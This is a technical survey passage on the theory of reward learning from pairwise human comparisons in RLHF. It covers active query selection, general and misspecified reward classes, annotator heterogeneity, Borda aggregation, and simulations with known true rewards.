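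## Proofs for comparisons chosen during learning

With a fixed dataset, the guarantees depend on which pairs labelers happened to compare. A learner that chooses the pairs can request comparisons in the directions its data cover poorly, so it needs far fewer labels.

### What one comparison is worth

For two responses a and a′ to the same prompt, let z = φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′). It is convenient here to sum over the comparisons instead of averaging:

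V = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ

The uncertainty of the reward difference is then

u(z) = ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} = √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

The proxy's error about the difference is at most the uncertainty u(z) times the radius of the confidence set. Since u(z) does not depend on the labels, the learner can compute it before collecting them. Comparing the pair once more changes u to u/√(1 + u²), so a large uncertainty drops below 1 while a small one hardly changes.

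In the running example, labelers compared A with B, whose features differ by (0.6, −0.4), and never saw C, which differs from A by (−0.8, 1.4). With λ = 0.1, the uncertainties are as follows.

| Comparisons so far | Uncertainty, A against B | Uncertainty, C against A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of A with B | 0.100 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 of A with B | 0.010 | 2.28 |
| 100 of A with B, 1 of C with A | 0.100 | 0.92 |
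| 100 of A with B, 10 of C with A | 0.100 | 0.31 |

The extra 9,900 comparisons of A with B reduce the uncertainty about C by 0.01, while one comparison of C with A reduces it by 1.37. The margin of error is still wide after one noisy answer but much narrower after ten.

### Comparing the policies that could still be best

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) builds a learning algorithm on this quantity. In each of T rounds, the learner runs two policies and a person says which resulting trajectory is better. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score that is linear in d known features of the trajectory. These features need not be sums over steps, so the score can depend on the whole history. The learner knows how actions change the state, so it can calculate the average features φ̄(π) of any policy π.

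In each round, the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood and surrounds them with a confidence set of radius γ that stays valid in every round. It keeps a policy π only if, for every other policy π′,

⟨θ̂, φ̄(π) − φ̄(π′)⟩ + γ · u(φ̄(π) − φ̄(π′)) ≥ 0

The learner drops π once another policy's estimated value exceeds π's by more than the uncertainty. From the policies that remain, it runs the two whose difference has the largest u. It therefore collects no labels for policies already found to be inferior, even if their exact values are still uncertain.

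The regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two policies from the best policy π*. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the learner never drops π*. Any remaining policy can fall short of π* by at most 2γ times the uncertainty of the difference between them, where one γ comes from the rule above and the other from the error in the weights. Since π* is also a candidate, that uncertainty is no larger than u_t, the uncertainty of the pair the learner chose in round t. So the total regret is at most 2γ(u₁ + … + u_T).

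What remains is to show that the chosen pairs cannot stay uncertain for long. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by exactly 1 + u_t². Taking logarithms and adding up,

Σₜ log(1 + u_t²) = log(det V_{T+1} / det V₁) ≤ d · log(1 + TL²/(dλ))

where L now limits the length of the feature differences. The inequality holds because a determinant is at most the d-th power of the average eigenvalue, and each comparison adds at most L² to the sum of the eigenvalues. Whenever u_t is at most 1, u_t² is at most 2·log(1 + u_t²), so

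Σₜ u_t² ≤ 2d · log(1 + TL²/(dλ))

Theorists call this the elliptic potential argument. With d = 10 and L = λ = 1, the total squared uncertainty is at most 92 after a thousand comparisons and at most 230 after a million. Only the sum of the squared uncertainties grows logarithmically. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the uncertainties themselves is at most √(T · Σₜ u_t²), which grows like √(dT·log T).

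The radius γ is of order κ√d, where κ is again the largest value of 1/σ′ over the allowed gaps. With the lengths of features and weights held fixed, the regret is therefore of order

κ · d · √T

up to logarithms, and the average loss per round shrinks like κd/√T. Known lower bounds for linear bandits imply that the dependence on d and T is nearly the best possible. Part of γ pays for a mismatch, because people compare single trajectories while u uses the average features of policies.

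If the learner does not know how actions change the state, it must estimate this too, and it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The regret still grows like √T but now also depends on the number of states and actions. The result gives little information about computing time. The candidates include every policy that depends on the history, and Pacchiano and colleagues note that the number of such policies grows faster than exponentially.

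### Choosing the prompts too

Regret counts the bad trajectories that a learner tries during learning. These hardly matter when people compare text. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that nobody is harmed when labelers rate two bad answers. Only the final policy matters, so the learner can choose the pairs it will learn most from.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, apply this to prompts as well as responses. In each round, their method (APO) asks for a comparison of the most uncertain pair of responses across all prompts. It measures uncertainty in a slope-weighted local norm like the one Li and colleagues use. After T answers, it averages the weight estimates from all rounds and picks the top-scoring response to each prompt.

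The guarantee covers the worst prompt, not just the average one. Take any prompt, and let z be the features of its best response minus those of the response the policy picks. The averaged weights rank the policy's pick at least as high, so the loss is at most the error of those weights along z. In every round z was among the possible questions, so its uncertainty never exceeded that of the question APO asked. The potential argument then bounds the loss on every prompt at once by order

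d · √(κ/T)

up to logarithms and powers of the limit on the weights.

Das and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners that pick prompts uniformly at random. Their abstract states that such a learner "suffers a constant sub-optimality", but the theorem proves only that this happens with high probability for some budget T and some problem. The proof uses N prompts with two responses each, and T must be far smaller than N. The features of the better response minus those of the worse are (1, 0) on all prompts but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining prompt. The true weights are (1/2, √3/2) times 2·log(N − 1), so the better response's true reward is higher by log(N − 1) on every prompt.

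With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the learner never draws the odd prompt and no labeler makes a mistake. The fitted weights then point along (1, 0) and rank the responses to the odd prompt in the wrong order. With N = 1,000 and T = 50, this happens at least 90 percent of the time, and the loss on the odd prompt is 6.9. The average loss over all prompts is only 0.007. After 5,000 uniform draws, the chance of having missed the odd prompt is below 1 percent. The result therefore shows only that uniform sampling can miss a rare kind of prompt when there are few draws.

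APO handles this problem easily. After one comparison on an ordinary prompt, uncertainty is highest on the odd prompt, and two correct labels are enough to make the fitted weights equal the true ones.

In tests, Das and colleagues used batches of comparisons and an unweighted V, which takes less computation to update. In one test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier replaced human labelers. A reward model fitted to 5 percent of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, predicted held-out preferences better than one fitted to 40 percent chosen at random. In a dialogue test with the small model Gemma 2B, the policy trained on chosen comparisons beat the policy trained on random ones in 60 percent of matchups. The researchers had deliberately filled the training pool for the dialogue test with nearly even comparisons to show the value of careful selection.

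### Fixing the questions in advance

APO needs an answer before it can ask the next question, whereas labelers usually work through large batches. Scheid and colleagues instead choose all the questions beforehand, which is possible because u depends only on features. Their method, ODPO, looks for a design, meaning a distribution π over the available feature differences b that says how often to ask about each. It minimises the largest squared uncertainty:

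g(π) = max over b of ‖b‖²_{V(π)⁻¹}, where V(π) = Σ_b π(b) bbᵀ

Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960 that the smallest achievable value is exactly d. No design can go below d, because the average of ‖b‖²_{V(π)⁻¹} over the questions asked is the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π), which is d, and a maximum cannot be below an average. After T questions chosen by the best design, every gap has an uncertainty of at most about √(d/T), including gaps between responses that nobody compared. For A, B and C, the best design splits the questions equally among the three pairs. With 99 questions, every gap has an uncertainty of √(2/99), or about 0.14.

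If features and weights have length at most 1 and T is at least d², the greedy policy's loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to logarithms. Scheid and colleagues prove that for d ≥ 16 every method loses at least

d · e⁻⁵ / (4√T)

on some problem. The two bounds agree in d and T, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 17,000. With 4,096 features, the upper bound on the expected loss falls below 2, the largest loss possible, only after about 70 billion comparisons.

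ODPO also needs the whole pool of prompts and responses at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks to zero if an adversary reveals the prompts one at a time. For instance, every prompt except the last may involve only one of two features, which leaves a single comparison to learn about the other.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs use only the width of the confidence interval for each reward gap and ignore its location. Suppose the interval for one gap runs from 2 to 8 and the interval for another runs from −0.4 to 0.6. A width-based design selects the first pair, although the data already show which response is better. Zhao and Jun divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward gap, so their method queries near ties more often. They prove that the method needs fewer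 labels on easier problems, and report better accuracy than earlier methods on real and synthetic data.

However, their goal is to rank every pair correctly, which is different from limiting the reward a policy loses. A policy that picks the worse response in a near tie loses almost no reward. Extra labels for near ties are therefore worthwhile if the reward model has to rank mediocre responses accurately, but much less so if it only has to lead to a good policy.

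### Comparing recorded trajectories

In medicine, a learner usually can't try out treatments. It may have records of past patients that don't include rewards, and doctors willing to say which course of treatment went better. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask which comparisons the doctors should make. The learner first uses the N_o recorded transitions to estimate how actions change the state. It then collects N_p comparisons, fits a reward, and picks a policy using pessimistic estimates of both the transitions and the reward.

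One option is to show the doctors pairs of recorded trajectories. The loss is then at most a term for errors in the estimated transitions, which shrinks like 1/√N_o, plus a term of order

α · κ · C_R / √N_p

up to logarithms. C_R measures how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy's rewards, and α is 1 for pairs picked at random and at most 1 for the most uncertain pairs. The theorem does not say how far below 1 α falls, and on hard problems it may not fall at all.

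The other option is to simulate new trajectories with the estimated transitions. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, follows the same principle as Dueling RL. It finds the policies that would be best under some plausible reward and simulates the two whose comparison is most uncertain. This removes the factor C_R from the bound because the learner creates the coverage it needs.

More comparisons can't reduce the loss from the estimated transitions. If that loss is at most ε_T, reaching a total loss of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² comparisons. For ε = 0.2, raising ε_T from 0.1 to 0.15 quadruples that number. Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return on a 0-to-100 scale.

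| Task | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated pairs | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The method in the last column can act in the environment, so it can improve its transition estimates as it runs. Pace and colleagues see simulated cases as a benefit in healthcare because experts don't need to look at real patients' records. This benefit depends on people being able to judge artificial trajectories, which is less certain when the simulator is poor.

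### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, rule out artificial trajectories for this reason. They also convert comparisons into approximate rewards and pass these to an existing learning algorithm, rather than designing a new one for comparisons.

The P2R interface first runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all the reward functions in its confidence set roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns the value that one of them gives. If not, labelers compare the two trajectories m times. P2R then finds the reward gap at which the logistic function equals the fraction of comparisons in which labelers preferred τ, returns that gap, and drops the reward functions that fit it badly. Every returned reward is too low by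 the same constant, r(τ₀), which doesn't change how policies rank. The same procedure works for single actions, with one state and action as the reference.

The returned rewards are slightly wrong, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). For tasks with H steps and finitely many states and actions, g(ε) is of order ε/H. If each step's reward is off by at most ε/(2H), no policy's total value is off by more than ε/2, so the policy that looks best is within ε of the best. Many algorithms for linear rewards tolerate errors of ε divided by a polynomial in d and H. Any other algorithm can be converted into one that tolerates errors of order one over the number of samples it uses.

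These tolerances are strict. For ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the error per step must be at most 0.005. When two actions have equal rewards, m answers give an estimate of the gap between their rewards with a standard error of 2/√m, so reducing the standard error even to 0.005 takes 160,000 answers about a single pair. The answers also have to be independent, which rules out asking the same person repeatedly.

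With P2R, the learning algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is of order

κ² · d_R² / g(ε)²

up to logarithms, where d_R is the eluder dimension of the possible rewards, roughly d when rewards are linear. Labelers therefore do no extra work when the learning algorithm needs more practice runs. Modifying the learning algorithm itself can be cheaper. In one case, Wang and colleagues reduce the dependence on d_R from cubic to linear, though the number of comparisons then also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

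The conversion works only if the noise in people's answers follows a known formula. Wang and colleagues prove that if the formula is unknown, or if people never err, comparisons may not determine the best policy. For example, if people always prefer A to B and B to C, their answers do not show whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A or C with equal probability.

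### When the features change during training

All these methods rely on a fixed φ. If engineers train the whole network, a design computed for the old features may cover the new ones badly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures how far features move when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and keeps them fixed during training. By the end, the overlap between the active features and those of the original model had fallen from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest shift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output, where the features for a linear reward are taken.

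Those measurements concern a policy, but a reward model can use a separate, frozen network. Scheid and colleagues suggest a small text encoder such as BERT. Freezing the features removes the drift, but the true reward must then be linear in features not adapted to the task.

Drift also harms the data already collected less than it harms the plan for collecting more. A person's preference for A over B remains valid however the network changes, so the learner can recompute V from the same texts with the new features and choose the next batch to fill in what the new V covers badly. A design fixed entirely in advance doesn't allow this correction. But recomputing V does not restore the proofs, because the new features depend on earlier labels and the confidence sets assume a feature map chosen without looking at those labels.

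*ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the network's own gradients as features, so the choice of comparisons depends on the model being trained. It favours pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs that labelers have already compared. Its uncertainty formula comes from theory about fully connected networks, but language models are not fully connected networks.

Experiments give mixed results on how much selection helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports matching or beating static datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little or no advantage over random sampling when models of up to 7 billion parameters learn by direct preference optimization from their own fresh responses. It attributes this partly to the variety of those responses, which fits the theory, since random sampling does badly mainly when an important direction is rare in the pool. But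 the experiment tested only one selection strategy, which chose prompts by entropy and pairs by reward margin, and did not test a design based on the covariance of the features.

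## Proofs for rewards that are not linear and preference models that are wrong

The guarantees so far mostly assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The true reward doesn't have to be linear if developers fit a class of functions that contains it. If the class doesn't contain it, or if people choose in some other way, the fitted reward converges to the wrong function, and more comparisons only shrink the confidence set around that function.

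### Any class that contains the true reward

Suppose developers choose among N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward. For a single comparison, the square root of the likelihood ratio between a candidate r and r* averages 1 − H². Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the two predictions agree. Over n independent comparisons these averages multiply, and the product is at most exp(−n·H̄²), where H̄² is the mean of H² over the compared pairs. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the candidates then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every r at once,

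½ · [log-likelihood of r − log-likelihood of r*] ≤ log(N/δ) − n·H̄²(r)

For the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ the left side cannot be negative, so H̄²(r̂) ≤ log(N/δ)/n. The squared difference between two predicted probabilities is at most 2H², and an error in probability corresponds to a reward-gap error at most κ times as large, where κ is again the largest value of 1/σ′ over the allowed gaps. Therefore

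average squared error of r̂'s reward gaps ≤ 2κ² · log(N/δ)/n

With a million candidates, gaps of at most 2 and 95 percent confidence, about 305,000 comparisons guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so N has to measure how many meaningfully different predictions they make. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the bracketing number. An ε-bracket is a lower and an upper function whose distance, summed over the two possible choices, is at most ε for every pair of responses. A reward belongs to the bracket if its predicted probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every reward in the class. The bound then uses N(1/n) in place of N, with different constants.

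For linear rewards this gives back d. If weights have length at most B and features length at most L, moving the weights by a distance s changes any gap by at most 2Ls and any probability by at most Ls/2. Balls of radius s = ε/(2L) around well-chosen weights therefore yield valid brackets, and (1 + 4BL/ε)^d of them are enough, so

log N(1/n) ≤ d · log(1 + 4BLn)

The extra logarithm is the price of generality. With BL = 1 and 39 million comparisons, it is about 19.

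### Coverage for a general class

A general reward class has no weight vectors to form an ellipsoid, so Zhan and colleagues keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum. In the finite case, the inequality above shows that ζ = 2·log(N/δ) is enough for this set to contain r*. Their method, FREEHAND, scores each policy by its lowest value, relative to a reference distribution of responses, under any reward in the set. The reference distribution replaces the vector v used for linear rewards.

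To define coverage, write e = r* − r for the error of a candidate reward r. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max over r of { E[e(a) − e(a′)] / √(mean of (e(aᵢ) − e(aᵢ′))² over compared pairs) }

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, a comes from π and a′ from the reference distribution, so the ratio compares how much r underrates the policy with how badly r misjudges the compared pairs. For linear rewards, C(π) is at most the coverage factor Λ(π) with v set to the average reference features. The earlier argument for pessimism then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, FREEHAND's policy π̂ satisfies

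J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C(π) · κ · √(c · log(N(1/n)/δ)/n)

for any target policy π, where c is a constant. If the target is the reference distribution itself, C(π) is zero. FREEHAND's policy is therefore at least as good as whatever produced the reference responses.

When people compare whole trajectories, the data must cover whole trajectories too. Suppose a task has two steps, left or right and then up or down, and the records contain only left–down and right–up, half each. Labelers find these equally good. Then either left–up or right–down may be best, and no number of comparisons between the two recorded trajectories will show which, even though each move appears in half the records. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps is not enough in general, even when the reward is a sum over steps. The gap widens as trajectories get longer. Over ten steps, each of a policy's moves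 may appear in half the records while the full sequence appears in only one of 1,024.

Comparisons of single actions avoid this problem, and for them the paper makes progress on the case Zhu and colleagues left open. Its method picks the action with the highest fitted advantage and needs no explicit pessimism. An action's advantage is zero if it is optimal, and otherwise minus the reward lost by taking it. The data must cover the states the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must come from a distribution that covers all actions. Near ties between the best action and the others must also be rare.

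FREEHAND's search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) replace this search with a maximum-likelihood reward and a KL penalty, and have the policy continue partial responses from the dataset during training. They prove that this method can match any policy the dataset covers, again for general reward classes.

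### A true reward outside the class

Maximum likelihood still converges when every candidate is wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the average KL divergence from people's actual choice probabilities to the predicted ones. With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood therefore minimises this average divergence over the compared pairs.

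For linear rewards, let θ† be the weights that achieve this minimum. The earlier proof works with θ† in place of θ*. It requires the noise terms in the gradient to average zero at the target weights, and they do at θ† because θ† minimises the expected loss, even if the model gets individual pairs wrong. (If the length limit B constrains the minimum, the average may not be zero, but the leftover term has a sign that only helps the bound.) So when every direction has data, the constant-free bound holds around θ†. With probability at least 1 − δ, ‖θ̂ − θ†‖_Σ is at most a radius R that shrinks like √(d/n). Let b be the root-mean-square error of θ† in predicting the true reward gaps between the compared pairs. By the triangle inequality, the fitted reward's error on those pairs is at most R + b.

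To reach a policy, choose a baseline distribution of responses. Suppose that a response from π paired with one from the baseline is at most k(π) times as likely as the same pair in the comparison data. The proxy's error about π's value relative to the baseline is then at most √k(π) times its error on the compared pairs. Adding the errors for the best and the learned policy gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (√k(π*) + √k(π̂)) · (R + b)

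More comparisons shrink R but not b. The coverage factor Λ cannot replace √k here, because the misfit is not linear in the features. A dataset may cover every direction the model can represent and still contain little information about a feature the model lacks.

Suppose the true reward is again 2 × accuracy + 0.5 × length, but the preference model's only input is length. In 90 percent of the comparisons, one response is 100 words longer and 0.5 more accurate, so its true advantage is 1.5. In the other 10 percent, the extra 100 words are padding and accuracy is 0.5 lower, so the true advantage is −0.5. The model assigns the same reward gap to both kinds of pair because the difference in length is the same. People prefer the longer response 77.4 percent of the time, so the fitted weight on length converges to 1.23 rather than 0.5.

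With 10,000 comparisons, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for this weight runs from 1.18 to 1.28. The root-mean-square misfit b is 0.60, but the error on padded pairs is 1.73. Padded pairs make up a tenth of the data, so k = 10 for a policy that always pads, and the bound is √10 × 0.60 ≈ 1.91, which is above the actual error.

A KL penalty reduces the damage but does not remove it. The quadratic formula for the penalised loss holds even if r̂ and r* belong to different classes, so with good coverage the loss has a floor of order ηb². If the padded and the shorter response are equally likely under the reference policy and η = 1, the plug-in policy's penalised loss is 0.33, however many comparisons there are.

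### Annotators who differ in reliability

Choice probabilities can also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula because some people judge more carefully than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one true reward but applies it with a different scale:

P(a₁ beats a₀) = σ(m(x) · [r*(s,a₁) − r*(s,a₀)])

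where x describes the annotator. An annotator with m = 1 follows the ordinary formula, one with m = 0 guesses, and one with a negative m tends to pick the worse response.

Ignoring such differences distorts the size of reward gaps. If half the annotators have m = 2 and half guess, a true gap of 1 produces a 69 percent win rate, which looks like a gap of 0.80. A true gap of 3 produces a 75 percent win rate, which looks like a gap of 1.09, only 36 percent larger.

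Liu and colleagues make m a linear function of annotator traits and estimate it together with the reward by alternating gradient steps. As the numbers of comparisons n and steps grow, the estimates become normally distributed around the true values. This gives the confidence interval

r̂(s,a) ± 1.96 · √(φᵀS²φ/n)

where S² is an estimated covariance matrix that includes the extra uncertainty from not knowing m.

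The interval requires the reward and scale to be linear in known features. One part of the scale function must also have a fixed coefficient, because otherwise doubling m and halving the reward would fit equally well. The data must cover every feature direction, the reward and scale estimates must interact only weakly, and the algorithm must start near the true values. Simulations support the formula but don't test these assumptions, because the simulated data satisfied the model. Nominal 95 percent intervals for rewards contained the true value 92 to 94 percent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 percent of the time with 600.

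Their interval for the difference between two rewards wrongly treats the errors in the two estimates as uncorrelated. It adds the two variances, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated even if the responses are independent. When the two responses have similar features, the errors largely cancel and the interval is too wide. In one example, with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183.

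### Annotators who want different things

If annotators disagree about what makes a response good, there may be no shared true reward to recover. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing that fitting a reward then combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how often a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

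The proof is short. Give each response to a prompt its own reward, assume unlimited comparisons, and draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r̂(a) to zero gives

Borda(a) = E[σ(r̂(a) − r̂(a′))]

where a′ is a random alternative. The right side increases with r̂(a), so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all found this identity for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the proof does not need that assumption.

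Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y. But if the three responses are equally common in the data, Y has the highest Borda score, and its fitted reward exceeds X's by about 0.31. Ranking Y above X is not obviously a mistake, since 40 percent of annotators rank X last and none rank Y last.

More troublingly, the ranking of X and Y depends on how often Z is sampled. If X and Y are equally common, Y outranks X only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A language model that produces many paraphrases of Z can therefore change whether X or Y ranks higher, even if nobody's opinion changes. Halpern and colleagues call this sensitivity to clones. Developers can also change the ranking by replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting.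 The rule then becomes Copeland's, which counts pairwise majority wins, and X comes first.

The Borda result also implies that Borda scores rank responses correctly even when annotators differ in reliability, as long as they share a true reward and every m is positive, because the pooled win rate still rises with the true gap. The sizes of the gaps are still wrong, which matters for a policy with a KL penalty. If features are shared across responses, the ranking may be wrong too.

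### Richer features and cyclic preferences

Pooled preferences may even form a cycle, in which case no reward fits them. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. To fit all three win rates, each response's reward would have to exceed that of the response it beats by log 2 ≈ 0.69, but these three differences must sum to zero. The best fit gives every response the same reward and misses each required difference by 0.69.

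Whether the model can detect the cycle depends on its features. The paper splits the excess loss exactly into embedding loss, which comes from features that treat different responses as identical, and agreement cost, which comes from distinctions the features preserve but no single reward can fit. With only one constant feature, the example has an embedding loss of about 0.038 and no agreement cost. With features that distinguish all three responses, it has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of about 0.038.

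Dong and colleagues prove two lower bounds: as features get richer, the bound on the embedding loss falls and the bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that an intermediate level of detail may be best. They also report that excess loss is often lowest at an intermediate dimension, both on synthetic data and on real ratings of jokes and sushi.

However, if the richer features contain all the information in the coarser ones, any reward built on the coarse features can also be built on the rich ones. The lowest achievable total loss therefore cannot rise, provided that the part of the model that turns features into a reward is flexible enough. An intermediate minimum must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or the theorem's limit on reward gaps. The decomposition does show that b has two sources and that a larger network can remove only the embedding loss.

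### Features observed with error

The features themselves may be wrong. A conversational system has access to a user's words but not the goals behind them, and the reward may depend on those goals. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that infers hidden states with Bayes' rule, using an estimated model of how states change and what observations they produce. The resulting beliefs, which are probabilities over hidden states, determine the features used to fit the reward.

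Let ε be a bound on the average belief error along a trajectory, and ζ a constant added to the data covariance, like λ earlier. For n comparisons of trajectories with T steps, their theorem bounds the weighted error of the fitted weights by three terms:

- a statistical term of order √d/(ρ√n), up to logarithms
- a mismatch term of order Tε/(ρ√ζ), with further factors for the sizes of features and weights
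- a regularisation term of order √ζ

Here ρ is the smallest logistic slope, the counterpart of γ for whole trajectories. More comparisons directly reduce only the statistical term. A large ζ protects against errors in the features but biases the result, and the theorem uses a ζ roughly proportional to ε. The last two terms then shrink like √ε, so halving them requires beliefs that are roughly four times as accurate.

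The theorem also requires old errors to fade, which holds if (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1. Here κ_P is the minimum overlap between the next-state distributions from any two hidden states, and κ_Φ is the corresponding minimum for the distributions of what the learner observes. If κ_Φ = 0.5, κ_P must exceed 0.6, which rules out nearly deterministic tasks.

The result helps show where the errors come from, but its numbers are much too loose to certify a system. With 30,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the formula for ε stays above 1, the largest possible belief error, until trajectories have at least 19 steps, even with a perfect model of the dynamics. At 19 steps, ρ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ if features and weights have length at most 1.

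### When pessimism trusts the wrong set

The proof that pessimism works requires the true reward to be in the confidence set. When the model is wrong, the concentration bound can hold even though the set excludes the true reward, because the bound concerns θ†.

In another example with the length-only model, the policy must answer a prompt with either a short response, which serves as the baseline, or a padded one whose true reward is 0.5 lower. If the weight limit keeps gaps below 2, the constant-free bound gives a 95 percent radius of about 30.8/√n.

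| Comparisons | Fitted advantage of padding | Radius | Lowest plausible advantage | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 3.08 | −1.85 | Short |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.25 | Padded |
| 10,000 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.92 | Padded |
| 1,000,000 | 1.23 | 0.03 | 1.20 | Padded |

Pessimism protects the policy only until n reaches about 630. After that, the method picks the padded response with growing confidence and loses 0.5 each time.

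Developers can allow for misspecification if they can bound it. Subtracting a penalty of √k(π) times the sum of the radius and b restores the proof, and the loss is then at most twice the best policy's penalty. In the example, the penalty on padding never falls below 1.91, so the method always keeps the short response. But this requires a limit on b, which depends on the unobserved true reward. Zolnouri and Cayci derive such a limit for belief error alone, but it depends on the distance between the estimated and true dynamics, which is also unknown.

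Tests are more practical, especially with repeated labels. In the example, the model predicts that about 15 of 20 labelers will prefer the padded response in a padded pair, but on average fewer than 8 will, so one such pair would usually expose the misfit. This test is impossible with only one label per pair, and comparing subgroups of pairs helps only if someone thinks to group them by accuracy.

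Liu and colleagues test whether annotators' reliability varies with their recorded traits, using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 annotators from 75 countries. For several traits, including age and familiarity with language models, the coefficient's confidence interval excludes zero, which is evidence against a common scale. But the intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all comparisons as independent. Each annotator contributed many comparisons, and the researchers built pairs from scores given to several responses at once. The test also assumes a shared linear reward, so it cannot detect a missing feature or a disagreement about values.

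Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring the misfit itself, because they can estimate pooled win rates from data in which many people rated the same jokes and ranked the same kinds of sushi. But a small misfit on existing pairs limits the loss only for policies that those pairs cover. Developers could check the misfit on other pairs by collecting repeated labels on responses from the trained policy, which would require another round of labeling.

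## Controlled experiments in which the true reward is known

Nobody can check a real reward model's weights against the true ones, so researchers test the proofs by choosing the true reward themselves. In small simulations, they choose a weight vector. In experiments with language models, they usually treat the scores of a second, larger reward model as the true reward and have that model label the comparisons instead of people.

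### Simulations with known weights

Zhu and colleagues ran their four-action counterexample 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The weighted error of the fitted weights shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but the greedy plug-in policy did not improve. The loss of the pessimistic policy, which uses the same fitted weights, fell toward zero.

The plug-in result matches the earlier calculation, which gave an average loss of about 0.27 because the single decisive answer is misleading 27 percent of the time. Over 100 runs, the standard error of that average is about 0.04.

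The pessimistic result requires a much smaller confidence radius than the proof gives. With the constant-free radius of 26.3/√n and action 3 as the baseline, the method would pick action 3 and lose 0.1 at every sample size in the experiment. A radius of 2/√n would work better. It penalizes actions 1 and 2 by at least 2, and no weights within the length limit give either action more than 1.63, so the method never picks them. The penalty on action 4 drops below its true reward of 0.1 at about n = 400. At these sample sizes, most of the benefit of pessimism therefore comes from avoiding the two bad actions, not from finding the best one. A confidence set this small excludes the true weights whenever the decisive answer is misleading, so the proof no longer applies, but the policy is still safe in this example.

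A second simulation, with three random features per response and random true weights, compared the two ways of fitting weights to rankings. Maximising the likelihood of whole rankings gave a smaller error than splitting them into pairs, and the gap was wider for rankings of nine responses than of four. The earlier variance formulas predict the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues simulated plug-in policies under a KL penalty. Each prompt x and each of six responses a was a random vector of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward was xᵀWa for a random 5 × 5 matrix W. The learner collected comparisons round by round. They compared the plug-in policy with optimistic policies, which added 0.3 or 0.5 times a response's uncertainty, measured relative to the reference policy, to its fitted reward. The plug-in policy's regret ended only slightly higher than that of the optimistic policies.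 In further runs with η set to 1, 2 and 3, the plug-in policy converged each time.

The simulation supports the theorem about learning in rounds more than the one about fixed datasets, because it included neither a fixed dataset nor a pessimistic policy. It also had only five repeats. The rewards, as described, violate the theorem's assumption that they lie between 0 and 1. The six rewards for a prompt typically span about 2, which loosens the limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy.

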